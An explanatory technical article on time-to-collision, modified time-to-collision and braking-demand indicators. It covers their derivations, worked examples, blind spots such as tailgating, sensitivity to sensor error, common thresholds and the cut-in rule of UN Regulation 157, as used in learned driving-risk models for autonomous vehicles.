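# Time-to-collision, modified time-to-collision and braking-demand indicators in learned models of driving risk for autonomous vehicles

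## Traffic conflicts and the three indicators: TTC, MTTC and DRAC

Time-to-collision (TTC), modified time-to-collision (MTTC) and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) each reduce the motion of two vehicles to one number, used as a proxy for crash risk. Traffic engineers call these numbers conflict indicators or surrogate safety measures. In their basic form, all three describe a leader and a follower in the same lane. TTC is the time left before the follower hits the leader if both keep their present speeds. MTTC is the time left if both keep their present accelerations. DRAC is the constant braking the follower needs to avoid hitting the leader.

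Engineers devised these indicators to assess the safety of roads and junctions without waiting for crashes. Developers of autonomous vehicles now use them in and around systems that learn from data to drive or to recognise danger. An indicator can be an input to a model (also called a feature), the label a model learns to predict, or part of the reward that a system tries to maximise in reinforcement learning, where it learns by trial and error. Developers also use indicators outside the learned model, either in a fixed rule that overrides the system's action when the indicator crosses a threshold or in a test of the finished system. In all these uses, an indicator is only as useful as its connection to real crashes, which depends first on the assumptions in its formula.

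### Why engineers count conflicts

Although crashes are numerous in total, they are rare at any one place. De Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, cite 6.7 million crashes in the United States in 2018, about 1.3 per million kilometres driven. That is one crash in roughly 770,000 km, or about 38 years of driving at 20,000 km a year. Deaths are about two hundred times rarer. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives the latest estimate from the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, of 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. It may therefore take a very long time for crash counts to show whether a new junction layout works or whether a software update made a fleet of cars safer.

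Crash counts are also unreliable. In *Traffic Conflicts as a Diagnostic Tool in Highway Safety*, Zegeer and Deen reviewed Kentucky's records in the 1970s and estimated that only 20 to 50 percent of crashes were reported. The state had marked 208 locations as hazardous because of their crash records, but inspectors found nothing that needed improving at 99 of them. Crashes at those 99 locations fell back to a normal level the following year without intervention, because chance had put them on the list. Zegeer and Deen also found that at 60 intersections averaging 11.1 crashes a year, one year's count predicted the next only to within about 10.9 crashes.

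A longer observation period reduces the noise, but Grayson, Hydén and colleagues (1984) pointed out in *The Malmö Study* that the road and its traffic have often changed by the time there are enough records. Standard crash reports also contain little about what the drivers did before the crash.

In 1967 two researchers at General Motors, Perkins and Harris, proposed counting traffic conflicts, which are more frequent than crashes. They sent observers to intersections to record more than twenty types of conflict, each identified by an evasive action such as braking or swerving. Observers counted fairly consistently. When Zegeer and Deen had pairs of observers count the same traffic in 15-minute periods, the two counts correlated at 0.86 at one site and 0.87 at another. But this consistency did not show that the observers were counting dangerous events. Many American studies treated a lit brake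 light as the sign of a conflict, and Grayson and colleagues objected that drivers also brake when slowing normally.

Researchers from several countries met in Oslo in 1977 and agreed on a definition of a traffic conflict that did not depend on brake lights. They defined it as an observable situation in which two or more road users come so close in space and time that they will collide unless somebody changes speed or direction. Other versions of the definition refer to a "risk" of collision. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, emphasises that an event counts as a conflict because of a hypothetical crash, one that would have happened had things gone differently. An observer can only guess whether it would have happened, but one can calculate this from measurements of position and speed.

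Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, had already proposed an objective way to detect near misses by measuring the time remaining until the two vehicles would collide (TTC). TTC falls as the vehicles approach, reaches a minimum, and rises again once one of them brakes or swerves. According to Davis and colleagues, Hayward took this minimum as the measure of how close the encounter had come to a crash. The Swedish school of conflict research instead recorded TTC when the evasive action began.

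Counting conflicts relies on viewing traffic events as a pyramid, with ordinary driving at the base, then conflicts, then near-crashes (events in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash), and crashes at the tip. The lower layers can be used to estimate crashes only if the proportions between layers stay reasonably steady. In 1982 the engineer Ezra Hauer expressed this as an equation in which the expected number of crashes equals the number of conflicts times the crash-to-conflict ratio. Swedish researchers estimated that ratio to be on the order of one in 100,000 for serious conflicts at an urban intersection. Davis and colleagues report that when sites elsewhere were compared, crashes sometimes rose with conflicts, sometimes fell as conflicts rose, and sometimes showed no relation to them.

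One suspected problem was that a single count mixed mild and severe conflicts, which presumably have very different chances of ending in a crash. Researchers therefore wanted a graded measure of severity. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), a review, traces DRAC to work by Cooper and Ferguson in 1976. Ozbay, Yang and colleagues introduced MTTC in *Derivation and Validation of New Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measure* (2008) for traffic simulations of highway sections, and reported a strong relationship with the crash records of a stretch of the New Jersey Turnpike. They warned against using it at intersections or for any conflicts except those between vehicles in line.

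### Deriving the formulas

Let D be the gap between the vehicles, from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. Where a data set records the position of each vehicle's front end, D is the difference between the two positions minus the length of the leader. Let Δv be the closing speed, the follower's speed minus the leader's, and Δa the relative acceleration, again follower minus leader. If both accelerations stay constant, the gap after t seconds is

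D − Δv·t − ½Δa·t²

and the vehicles touch when this reaches zero.

For TTC, suppose that both speeds stay constant, so that Δa is zero and the last term drops out. The gap then shrinks at a steady rate and

TTC = D/Δv.

The formula is meaningful only when Δv is positive. If the two speeds are equal, it divides by zero, and if the leader is faster, it gives a negative time.

MTTC keeps the last term. The time to contact solves the quadratic equation

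½Δa·t² + Δv·t − D = 0

whose solutions are t = (−Δv ± √(Δv² + 2Δa·D))/Δa. Yang, Ozbay and Bartin (2010), in *Application of Simulation-Based Traffic Conflict Analysis for Highway Safety Evaluation*, take the smallest non-negative solution, and fall back on D/Δv when Δa is zero. The idea of solving a quadratic was not entirely new in 2008. *Adjusted Minimum Time-To-Collision* (2005) had done so for driving-simulator experiments, in the narrower case of a braking leader and a follower at constant speed.

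Three situations can arise:

- If Δa is positive, the follower is gaining speed relative to the leader, and the equation has exactly one positive solution. On paper a collision always comes, even if the leader is the faster vehicle at the moment.
- If Δa is zero, MTTC equals TTC and needs a positive closing speed.
- If Δa is negative, the closing speed is shrinking. The vehicles collide only if they started with enough closing speed to use up the gap first, which means that Δv must be positive and Δv² at least 2|Δa|·D. When there are two positive solutions, the later one describes the leader catching up again after the vehicles have passed through each other, so the earlier one is the real one.

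MTTC improves on TTC in encounters where the follower is no faster than the leader. Yang and colleagues sorted encounters by whether the follower is faster and by whether each vehicle is accelerating, braking or holding its speed. The follower is no faster in nine of their combinations, and TTC is undefined in all nine, even though a collision is certain in two of them and possible in three more.

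DRAC answers a question about braking. Suppose that the leader keeps its speed and the follower brakes at once at a constant rate b. The closing speed falls to zero after Δv/b seconds. Over that time it averages half its starting value, so the follower uses up a distance of Δv²/(2b). The weakest braking that works uses up exactly the gap, which gives

DRAC = Δv²/(2D).

*Traffic flow clustering framework using drone video trajectories* (2023) gives this formula. Some works, including *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026), omit the 2, which doubles every value.

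Since D/Δv is TTC, the formula can also take the shape

DRAC = Δv/(2·TTC).

The formula includes a 2 because a follower that brakes at exactly the required rate closes the gap at half its original closing speed on average, and so has twice the TTC in which to brake. The same relation appears in the Swedish technique. When its users moved from urban to rural intersections, they found that TTC alone no longer graded conflicts properly and that they also had to account for speed. Svensson and Hydén ended up grading severity by the ratio of TTC to closing speed. Davis and colleagues observe that this ratio is inversely proportional to the braking needed to stop within the TTC. By the formula above, it also equals 1/(2·DRAC), so the Swedish researchers had arrived at a measure equivalent to DRAC.

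DRAC is also related to MTTC. When Δa is negative, a collision occurs if and only if Δv² ≥ 2|Δa|·D, which is equivalent to |Δa| ≤ Δv²/(2D). The right-hand side is DRAC, so MTTC exists for a braking follower if and only if its deceleration relative to the leader does not exceed DRAC.

### A worked example

A follower travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 30 m behind a leader travelling at a constant 14 m/s. The closing speed is 6 m/s, so TTC is 30/6 = 5.0 s and DRAC is 6²/(2 × 30) = 0.6 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. If the follower decelerates at 0.4 m/s², less than DRAC, MTTC is 6.3 s. At 0.6 m/s², the two vehicles just touch after 10 s, at equal speeds. At 0.7 m/s², the MTTC equation has no solution because the vehicles do not collide.

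Suppose the leader now brakes at 3 m/s² while the follower continues at 20 m/s. The relative acceleration is 3 m/s², so the equation becomes 1.5t² + 6t − 30 = 0, and its positive solution is about 2.9 s. When the leader starts braking, neither speed has changed yet, so TTC is still 5.0 s and DRAC is still 0.6 m/s². Both values greatly understate the danger. The leader will travel another 33 m before stopping, which gives the follower 63 m to stop from 20 m/s. The follower must therefore brake at about 3.2 m/s², more than five times the DRAC value.

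The table below sets out the two situations just described and four others.

| Encounter | Gap | Closing speed | Relative acceleration | TTC | MTTC | DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower at 20 m/s, leader at 14 m/s, both steady | 30 m | 6 m/s | 0 | 5.0 s | 5.0 s | 0.6 m/s² |
| The same, as the leader starts braking at 3 m/s² | 30 m | 6 m/s | 3 m/s² | 5.0 s | 2.9 s | 0.6 m/s² |
| Short gap, slow approach | 6 m | 4 m/s | 0 | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.3 m/s² |
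| Long gap, fast approach | 50 m | 20 m/s | 0 | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| Tailgating, both at 30 m/s | 5 m | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| The same, as the leader starts braking at 6 m/s² | 5 m | 0 | 6 m/s² | undefined | 1.3 s | 0 |

The MTTC equation wrongly assumes that a braking car keeps decelerating after it stops, and so begins to reverse. This does not affect the example above, because the leader comes to rest after 4.7 s, well after the predicted contact. With a gap of 100 m instead of 30 m, the formula gives 6.4 s, by which time the leader would be reversing towards the follower at 5 m/s in the model. The true time is 6.6 s. The difference is small here, but careful software checks for this error. MTTC is also limited more broadly because accelerations seldom stay constant for long. *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023)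 therefore restricts MTTC to situations in which they do.

A learned model needs a number in every row of its data, so programmers have to decide what to enter when an indicator has no value. TTC grows without limit as the closing speed approaches zero, and DRAC does the same as the gap approaches zero. DRAC also squares the closing speed, which removes its sign, so a leader pulling away at 6 m/s from 30 m ahead yields the same 0.6 m/s² as one that the follower is approaching at that speed. *HERMES* (2026), a model that forecasts conflicts at signalised intersections, treats both indicators as undefined when the distance is below 0.001 m or the relative speed is below 0.001 m/s, and discards DRAC values above 10 m/s². *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) instead uses the inverse of TTC, for which a larger value always means greater danger and which stays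 finite in calm traffic. It sets both the inverse and DRAC to zero when the vehicles are not closing, which makes them appear to be in no danger.

### Time to react and room to brake

TTC and DRAC can rank the same two encounters in opposite orders. A follower 6 m behind its leader and closing at 4 m/s has a TTC of 1.5 s and a DRAC of 1.3 m/s². Another follower, 50 m behind its leader and closing at 20 m/s, has a TTC of 2.5 s and a DRAC of 4.0 m/s². The second encounter is less dangerous by TTC, but its DRAC is three times as high.

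TTC and DRAC rank the two cases differently because DRAC assumes that the follower brakes immediately. Suppose instead that each follower waits one second before braking. The short gap has then shrunk to 2 m, and its follower needs to brake at 4.0 m/s². The long gap has shrunk to 30 m, and its follower needs 6.7 m/s². After 1.25 seconds both followers need 8 m/s², close to the most that a car can manage on a dry road. For any longer delay, the short gap is the worse of the two. So TTC mostly measures how long a driver has to react, and DRAC measures how hard the braking will be if the reaction is immediate. Which ranking is right depends on how quickly the driver reacts. The fast approach may be more dangerous for an attentive driver or a computer that reacts within a fraction of a second, and the close one for somebody looking at a phone.

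Carmakers traditionally use TTC to trigger the warnings of automatic emergency braking systems. *Optimizing Collision Warnings* (2026) criticises this practice because TTC leaves out the car's braking behaviour, which differs between vehicles and includes the maximum deceleration and the lag before the brakes take effect. DRAC also leaves out the car's braking ability, and De Gelder and colleagues note that it does not measure risk until it is compared with the braking the vehicle can achieve. The 4.0 m/s² required in the fast approach is a firm stop on dry asphalt but may be out of reach on ice. The Crash Potential Index makes this comparison by measuring how often, or for how long, DRAC exceeds the vehicle's maximum braking rate.

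A fixed limit on TTC sets a minimum gap that grows in proportion to the closing speed, while a fixed limit on DRAC sets one that grows with the square of the closing speed. Whatever the two limits are, the TTC limit is therefore stricter at low closing speeds and the DRAC limit at high ones. American research on collision warnings used boundaries of both kinds, and one of its dividing lines between near-crashes and crashes sets the gap in proportion to the square of the closing speed, as a DRAC limit does.

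Neither indicator measures how bad the crash would be. If nobody braked, the first follower would hit its leader at 4 m/s and the second at 20 m/s, with 25 times the energy for vehicles of the same mass. In *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, Gettman and Head report that researchers disagreed about TTC for this reason. Some regarded it as the measure of safety. Others disputed that a lower TTC means a more severe crash, mainly because TTC leaves out speed, and some of them preferred the deceleration rate. Gettman and Head agree that a lower TTC does not mean a more severe crash, but they accept that it means a more probable collision.

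Probability also depends on the setting. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a TTC of 3 s, which could be dangerous between vehicles travelling fast on a highway but unremarkable between drivers cooperating in a lane change, or for a car slowing towards an urban intersection. This makes it hard to choose a single threshold, and is a reason to give a learned model other facts about the scene along with the indicator, so that the model can learn when a given value matters.

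### The blind spot: tailgating

The most serious gap shared by all three indicators is that they miss the danger of following too closely at a matched speed. When one car follows 5 m behind another on a motorway, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the closing speed is zero, so TTC is undefined and DRAC is zero. If their accelerations are also equal, MTTC is undefined too. A system that relies on these indicators alone therefore cannot distinguish the tailgating car from one on an empty road.

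Now the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. During that second the follower gains ½·6·1² = 3 m on the leader, which leaves a gap of 2 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s. From then on both cars slow down at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 6 m/s and the remaining gap closes in a third of a second. They collide about 1.3 s after the leader starts braking.

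The three indicators respond to the leader's braking at different speeds. MTTC drops from undefined to 1.3 s the moment the braking begins, because its formula includes acceleration. TTC and DRAC respond only as a difference in speed builds up. After half a second, the closing speed is 3 m/s, TTC is 1.4 s and DRAC is only 1.1 m/s². After one second, TTC is 0.3 s and DRAC is 9 m/s². Even that DRAC is too low, because the formula assumes the leader holds a constant speed, and this one is still braking. The follower would need to brake at 15 m/s², which no ordinary tyre can deliver. The crash became unavoidable while DRAC was still at values that would look harmless in city traffic.

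Behbahani, Nadimi and colleagues (2014), in *Developing a New Surrogate Safety Indicator Based on Motion Equations*, found the same weakness at the end of a successful evasion. A follower that has braked just enough to match its leader's speed has an infinite TTC and counts as safe, although it is closer to the leader than before. If the leader slows a few moments later, TTC drops from infinity to a small value. Behbahani and colleagues concluded that the risk at such a moment depends on what the leader does next, and estimated that risk from how often leaders on a Californian freeway changed speed by a given amount.

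An older model of rear-end crashes, published by Brill in 1972 and set out by Davis and colleagues, handles tailgating correctly. In this model, the follower avoids a crash if its initial gap plus the leader's stopping distance is at least the distance it travels before reacting plus its own stopping distance. For example, if both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 5 m apart, and brake at 6 m/s², each stopping distance is 75 m. If the follower takes one second to react, it needs 30 + 75 = 105 m but has only 5 + 75 = 80 m, so it crashes. When speeds and braking are equal, the stopping distances cancel, and the follower avoids a crash only if its time gap is at least as long as its reaction time. Here the time gap is 5/30, or 0.17 s, and a safe gap would have been at least 30 m.

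However, the model needs assumptions about reaction time and how hard each car might brake, which sensors cannot measure. A simpler remedy is to add the time gap, usually called time headway, as an indicator. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* gives its network the inverse of headway alongside the inverse of TTC and DRAC. For the tailgater, inverse headway is 6 per second, while the other two inputs are zero.

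### What sensor error does to the numbers

The formulas treat D, Δv and Δa as known. In practice a vehicle or a roadside camera estimates them, and errors in these estimates affect the three indicators to different degrees.

If the follower is 6 m behind its leader and closing at 4 m/s, with an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s either way, TTC lies between 1.3 s and 1.7 s. DRAC lies between 1.0 and 1.7 m/s², a much wider relative range, because it depends on the square of the closing speed. An error in the gap affects both about equally. The same speed error has a far larger effect when the vehicles are closing slowly. At a true closing speed of 1 m/s, TTC could come out anywhere from 4 s to 12 s. When the closing speed is near zero, the error can change its sign, so the indicator can be defined in one frame and undefined in the next.

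The measuring method alone can change how dangerous a road appears. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) used the Next Generation Simulation project's camera recordings of individual vehicles on American freeways to compare TTC values calculated from the vehicles' momentary motion with values estimated as if from a fixed point on the road. The fixed-point estimates consistently understated how often small, dangerous TTC values occurred. For some vehicles they gave a positive TTC, which implies a closing gap, when the gap was opening according to their momentary motion.

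MTTC is the noisiest of the three because it needs accelerations, and many data sets contain only positions. Speeds must then be calculated from the differences between successive positions, and accelerations from the differences between successive speeds. Dividing by a short time interval at each step amplifies the error. The Next Generation Simulation recordings give a position every tenth of a second. If each position is off by up to 10 cm, a speed calculated from two successive frames can be wrong by up to 2 m/s, and an acceleration from three frames by up to 40 m/s², several times harder than any car can brake.

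Analysts don't use such raw values. They usually smooth the tracks over time first (*HERMES*, for example, computes its indicators from filtered trajectories), but smoothing delays and flattens sudden changes such as the onset of braking, which is when MTTC improves on TTC. Errors that remain after smoothing can still change MTTC substantially. For the two tailgating cars, whose true relative acceleration is zero, an error of 0.5 m/s² in one direction produces an MTTC of 4.5 s, and the same error in the other direction produces none. A model trained on MTTC from camera tracks may therefore learn effects of the filter as well as the behavior of the traffic.

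### Beyond a single lane

The derivations so far are one-dimensional, but vehicles also collide when they change lanes, turn or cross. Two-dimensional versions of TTC handle this in one of two ways. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that computes one TTC along the road and another across it. Each is valid only if the vehicles would overlap in the other direction at the predicted moment, and the method uses the smaller valid value. The paper's version allows for the differing angles of a tractor and its trailer, and has a constant-acceleration variant that corresponds to MTTC. In 30 simulated cut-ins by a lorry, it identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, against 7 of 15 for the earlier method. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (Eggert and Puphal, 2023) replaces the moment of collision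 with the moment of closest approach, and also uses the distance between the vehicles at that moment. This covers near misses, for which ordinary TTC has no value. When two vehicles drive in line, the time to closest approach reduces to D/Δv.

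## Where the thresholds come from, and the cut-in rule of UN Regulation 157

TTC and DRAC change smoothly as two vehicles approach each other, so someone has to choose the value at which ordinary driving becomes a conflict. Most researchers take that value from earlier work, using 1.5 s for TTC, or 3 to 4 s to include uncomfortable situations as well as dangerous ones, and about 3.35 m/s² for DRAC. These figures all describe human drivers, but developers now apply them to automated vehicles too. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, sets a legally binding TTC limit.

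### The usual limits

The 1.5 s limit comes from the Swedish conflict technique. *Assessing Surrogate Safety Measures using a Safety Pilot Model Deployment Dataset* (He, Qin and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to Hydén and Linderholm, who used it in 1984 to detect severe conflicts. They applied it to the time left before a collision when the driver started to brake or swerve. Analysts who work from recorded trajectories often apply the same figure to the lowest TTC in the whole encounter, which counts more encounters as conflicts. Suppose a follower is 20 m behind its leader and closing at 10 m/s when it starts to brake at 3 m/s². TTC at that moment is 2.0 s, so the Swedish method would not count a severe conflict. But the gap keeps shrinking while the follower brakes, and TTC falls to 1.49 s before it rises again. A program that applies the 1.5 s limit to the minimum TTC would count the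 same encounter as a conflict.

He and colleagues trace the 4 s limit to van der Horst's 1991 work on TTC as a cue for braking, and describe the limit as the boundary between safe and uncomfortable situations. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver at this limit needs to brake at only 1.25 m/s² to avoid a crash.

The DRAC limit is a metric conversion of 11 feet per second squared. American road designers assume almost the same rate, 3.4 m/s², when they calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see to stop, because most drivers can brake that hard and keep control of the car. A DRAC above the limit therefore means that the follower needs to brake harder than designers expect of an ordinary driver. A crash is not necessarily near, since tyres on a dry road can brake the car more than twice as hard as the limit.

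The two common limits, a TTC of 1.5 s and a DRAC of 3.35 m/s², rarely pick out the same encounters. Because DRAC equals Δv/(2·TTC), they coincide only when the closing speed is 2 × 1.5 × 3.35, or about 10 m/s (36 km/h). At 5 m/s, the TTC limit is reached at a gap of 7.5 m and the DRAC limit at 3.7 m. At 20 m/s, the gaps are 30 m for TTC and 60 m for DRAC. A researcher will therefore find more conflicts with TTC than with DRAC in recordings of slow urban traffic, and fewer in recordings made near the end of a motorway queue.

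### Limits in current use

Recent work on AI drivers uses a much wider range of values. *AgentDrive* is a collection of 300,000 driving scenarios that large language models wrote for training and testing AI systems. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) run the scenarios in a simulator and set limits on the lowest TTC of each run, at 0.5 s for "unsafe" and 1.0 s for "near-miss". They describe these limits as consistent with established standards in traffic safety analysis but cite none, and the Swedish figure is three times their "unsafe" limit. They also tell the language models to aim for a minimum TTC of 4.0 s when writing easy scenarios, 2.5 s for medium and 1.5 s for hard.

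The table shows what each value demands of the follower's brakes.

| TTC limit | Example of use | Closing speed at which DRAC is 3.35 m/s² | DRAC when closing at 5 m/s | DRAC when closing at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | "Unsafe" in AgentDrive | 3.4 m/s | 5.0 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | "Near-miss" in AgentDrive | 6.7 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Swedish technique | 10.1 m/s | 1.7 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
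| 2.5 s | Medium scenario in AgentDrive | 16.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 4.0 s | Van der Horst's comfort limit | 26.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a car with a TTC of 0.5 s would have to brake at 20 m/s² to avoid a crash, which no road car can do. The "unsafe" limit is therefore a meaningful warning only at low closing speeds, and at high ones it only identifies runs in which braking could no longer prevent a crash.

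The choice matters because Ferrag and colleagues use the limit to label training data. They label a run unsafe if the car crashes, crosses a red light or has a TTC below 0.5 s. They do not use the 1.0 s limit. If TTC falls to 0.6 s in a run where the car stops at a red light and then crosses on green, the run is labelled "safe goal", and a model trained on these labels learns from it as an example of good driving.

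### The cut-in rule

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane on a motorway and control its speed without the driver supervising. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation dates from June 2020, entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, an amendment of June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

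A cut-in is a hard case for such a system, since another driver can remove most of its safe gap in a second or two. No system can avoid every resulting crash, so the regulation has to state which ones it must avoid. In the amended text from UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the duty applies when three conditions hold:

- The other vehicle is slower than the automated one and keeps its speed constant.
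- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before it intrudes into the lane.
- At the moment of intrusion, TTC exceeds v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v_rel is the closing speed.

Intrusion happens when the outside of the other car's nearest front tyre reaches a line 0.3 m inside the automated car's lane.

The third condition looks like a TTC limit but is a braking limit in disguise. Writing Δv for the closing speed and D for the gap, and replacing TTC with D/Δv, gives

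D/Δv > Δv/(2·6) + 0.35.

Multiplying by Δv turns it into a condition on the gap:

D > Δv²/(2·6) + 0.35·Δv.

The last term is the distance that the cars close in 0.35 s. If one moves it to the left and rearranges, the condition becomes

Δv²/(2·(D − 0.35·Δv)) < 6 m/s².

The left-hand side is the standard DRAC formula, applied to the gap that remains after 0.35 s. The system must therefore avoid the crash if waiting 0.35 s and then braking at less than 6 m/s² would be enough to do so.

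At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3.5 m during the delay and 8.3 m while the system brakes, so the system must avoid a crash with any car that cuts in more than 11.8 m ahead, a TTC of 1.18 s. At 20 m/s the distances are 7 m and 33.3 m, for a total of 40.3 m and a TTC of 2.02 s. The TTC limit rises with closing speed because the braking demand stays the same. It reaches the Swedish threshold of 1.5 s at 13.8 m/s, roughly the closing speed when a lorry travelling at 80 km/h pulls out in front of a car travelling at 130 km/h.

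Raising the DRAC threshold from 3.35 to 6 m/s² reduces the number of conflicts counted, but raising the braking rate in the cut-in rule makes the system responsible for more crashes, because harder braking makes more of them avoidable. If the rule used 3.35 m/s² instead of 6, the system would have to avoid a crash at a closing speed of 10 m/s only if the gap exceeded 18.4 m.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) lists a paper that Germany submitted in February 2020 to explain its cut-in proposals. The terms of the formula were still undecided when the working party met that month.

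#### What the rule leaves out

The condition that the other car keeps its speed matches the assumption behind TTC and DRAC, but drivers who cut in often brake as well, sometimes because of the slow traffic they are joining. A separate clause requires the system to avoid hitting a lead car that brakes as hard as it can, but only if no cut-in has reduced the following distance below the minimum, so neither clause covers a driver who cuts in close and then brakes. In such cases the system must still minimise the risk, though the regulation accepts that it may not avoid the crash, and it must not switch off or change its control strategy unreasonably.

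The formula also has no term for the road surface. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the system needs 13.5 m to avoid a crash at a closing speed of 10 m/s, but the formula gives 11.8 m.

The regulation addresses tailgating, which TTC and DRAC do not detect, by setting a minimum time gap. For a passenger car, the gap rises from 1.0 s at 7 km/h to 1.6 s (26.7 m) at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, national rules set the minimum.

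By fixing the moment of measurement, the regulators also avoided a problem with TTC in cut-ins. A one-lane TTC is undefined until the other car enters the lane. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues replayed the recorded movements from a simulated cut-in that ended in a crash. They found that a TTC alarm set at 1 s had not sounded by the first moment at which no manoeuvre could have saved the car, because the program did not yet treat the intruding car as a leader. In another simulated crash, both cars moved into the same lane, and the alarm also failed, because the leader was faster. Raising the alarm limit would not have helped in either case, because TTC was undefined. Yan and colleagues tested only three scenarios, so their results show that the failure happens but not how common it is.

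#### The two reference drivers

An annex to the regulation gives guidance on which crashes are avoidable when a car cuts in, when the leader swerves out of the lane to reveal a slower vehicle, and when the leader brakes. It contains two driver models, either of which can serve as the standard. One represents a competent and careful human driver who takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk, starts braking 0.75 s later, and brakes at up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). This driver waits more than twice as long as the cut-in formula allows, but brakes harder. The other model uses fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree, and starts to brake gently before the situation becomes urgent.

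Both models avoid crashes by braking alone. A real driver can sometimes steer into an empty lane, so a crash that neither model could prevent may still have been avoidable.

#### The 2026 regulations

In June 2026 UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take a different approach from Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle can handle the whole driving task), and monitor the vehicle after it goes on sale. This summary mentions no limit on TTC or braking. S&P Global reports that the vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.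 That standard does not specify which indicator, if any, a manufacturer should use to show this.

The new rules may also displace the cut-in formula for the lane keeping systems it was written to cover. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), which went to a vote at the same June session, would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it is already approved under the new regulation. The manufacturer would then have to defend the system's handling of cut-ins in the safety case, without Regulation 157's formula for determining which crashes count as avoidable.

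### One encounter, three values of DRAC

A DRAC threshold depends on the formula used to calculate DRAC, and published formulas differ. In the earlier example of a follower travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader travelling at 14 m/s, the standard formula gives 0.6 m/s². *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* leaves out the factor of 2, and He and colleagues use the difference between the squared speeds together with a reaction time of 0.92 s.

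| Version | Formula | Result | Above 3.35 m/s²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Δv²/(2D) | 0.6 m/s² | No |
| *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* | Δv²/D | 1.2 m/s² | No |
| He and colleagues | (V_S² − V_F²)/(2(D − 0.92·V_S)) | 8.8 m/s² | Yes |

In the last formula, V_S is the follower's speed and V_F is the leader's. The result would mean that most cars cannot brake hard enough for an ordinary approach.

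Two things inflate the result. First, the formula uses the difference between the squared speeds, 400 − 196 = 204, which gives the distance the follower covers while slowing from 20 to 14 m/s, but compares that distance with the gap alone, ignoring how far the leader moves in the meantime. This raises the answer from 0.6 to 3.4 m/s². Second, the formula subtracts the full 18.4 m that the follower travels in 0.92 s, although the leader travels 12.9 m in the same time and the gap shrinks by only 5.5 m. Applying the delay to the closing speed, as in Regulation 157, gives 0.74 m/s².

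He and colleagues' formula is correct for a stationary leader, because V_F is then zero and the road distance equals the closing distance. The error grows as the leader's speed approaches the follower's. He and colleagues treat DRAC as infinite, and a collision as certain, when the gap is shorter than the distance the follower covers in 0.92 s. At 20 m/s, this applies to every gap below 18.4 m if the follower is even slightly faster than the leader. A car closing at 0.1 m/s from 18 m would therefore have an infinite DRAC, although it would take three minutes to reach its leader.

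The missing factor of 2 doubles every DRAC value but leaves the order of the encounters unchanged, so a learned model can correct for it. A neural network can halve the weight it applies to that input, and a decision tree can split at 6.7 instead of 3.35. If the programmers rescale each input by its spread before training, as they often do, the factor disappears. A fixed threshold does not adjust, so comparing the doubled DRAC with 3.35 m/s² amounts to applying a limit of 1.7 m/s², which will count many normal approaches as conflicts.

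The spiking network in *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* lies between these cases. It starts with thresholds from the literature, 1.5 s for TTC and 3.3 m/s² for DRAC, and adjusts them until its output matches the moments at which people braked in a driving simulator. Its DRAC formula gives twice the standard value, so its initial threshold is equivalent to 1.65 m/s² on the standard scale. Training could have doubled the threshold to correct for this, but raised it only slightly. The network's other weights can also compensate, so its predictions may be no less accurate, but its final threshold is not a reliable measure of the braking rate at which people become alarmed.

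Such rescaling cannot undo the formula of He and colleagues, because their formula changes how encounters rank by severity. If both vehicles in the example drove 10 m/s slower, the closing speed and the gap would be the same and the standard DRAC would still be 0.6 m/s², but their formula would give 2.0 instead of 8.8. A model that received only the indicator could not correct for this, though one that also received both speeds and the gap could learn to. Even a factor of 2, which is otherwise harmless, gives a model wrongly scaled inputs if a developer trains it with one formula and then runs it on data prepared with the other.

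### What does a TTC of two seconds mean?

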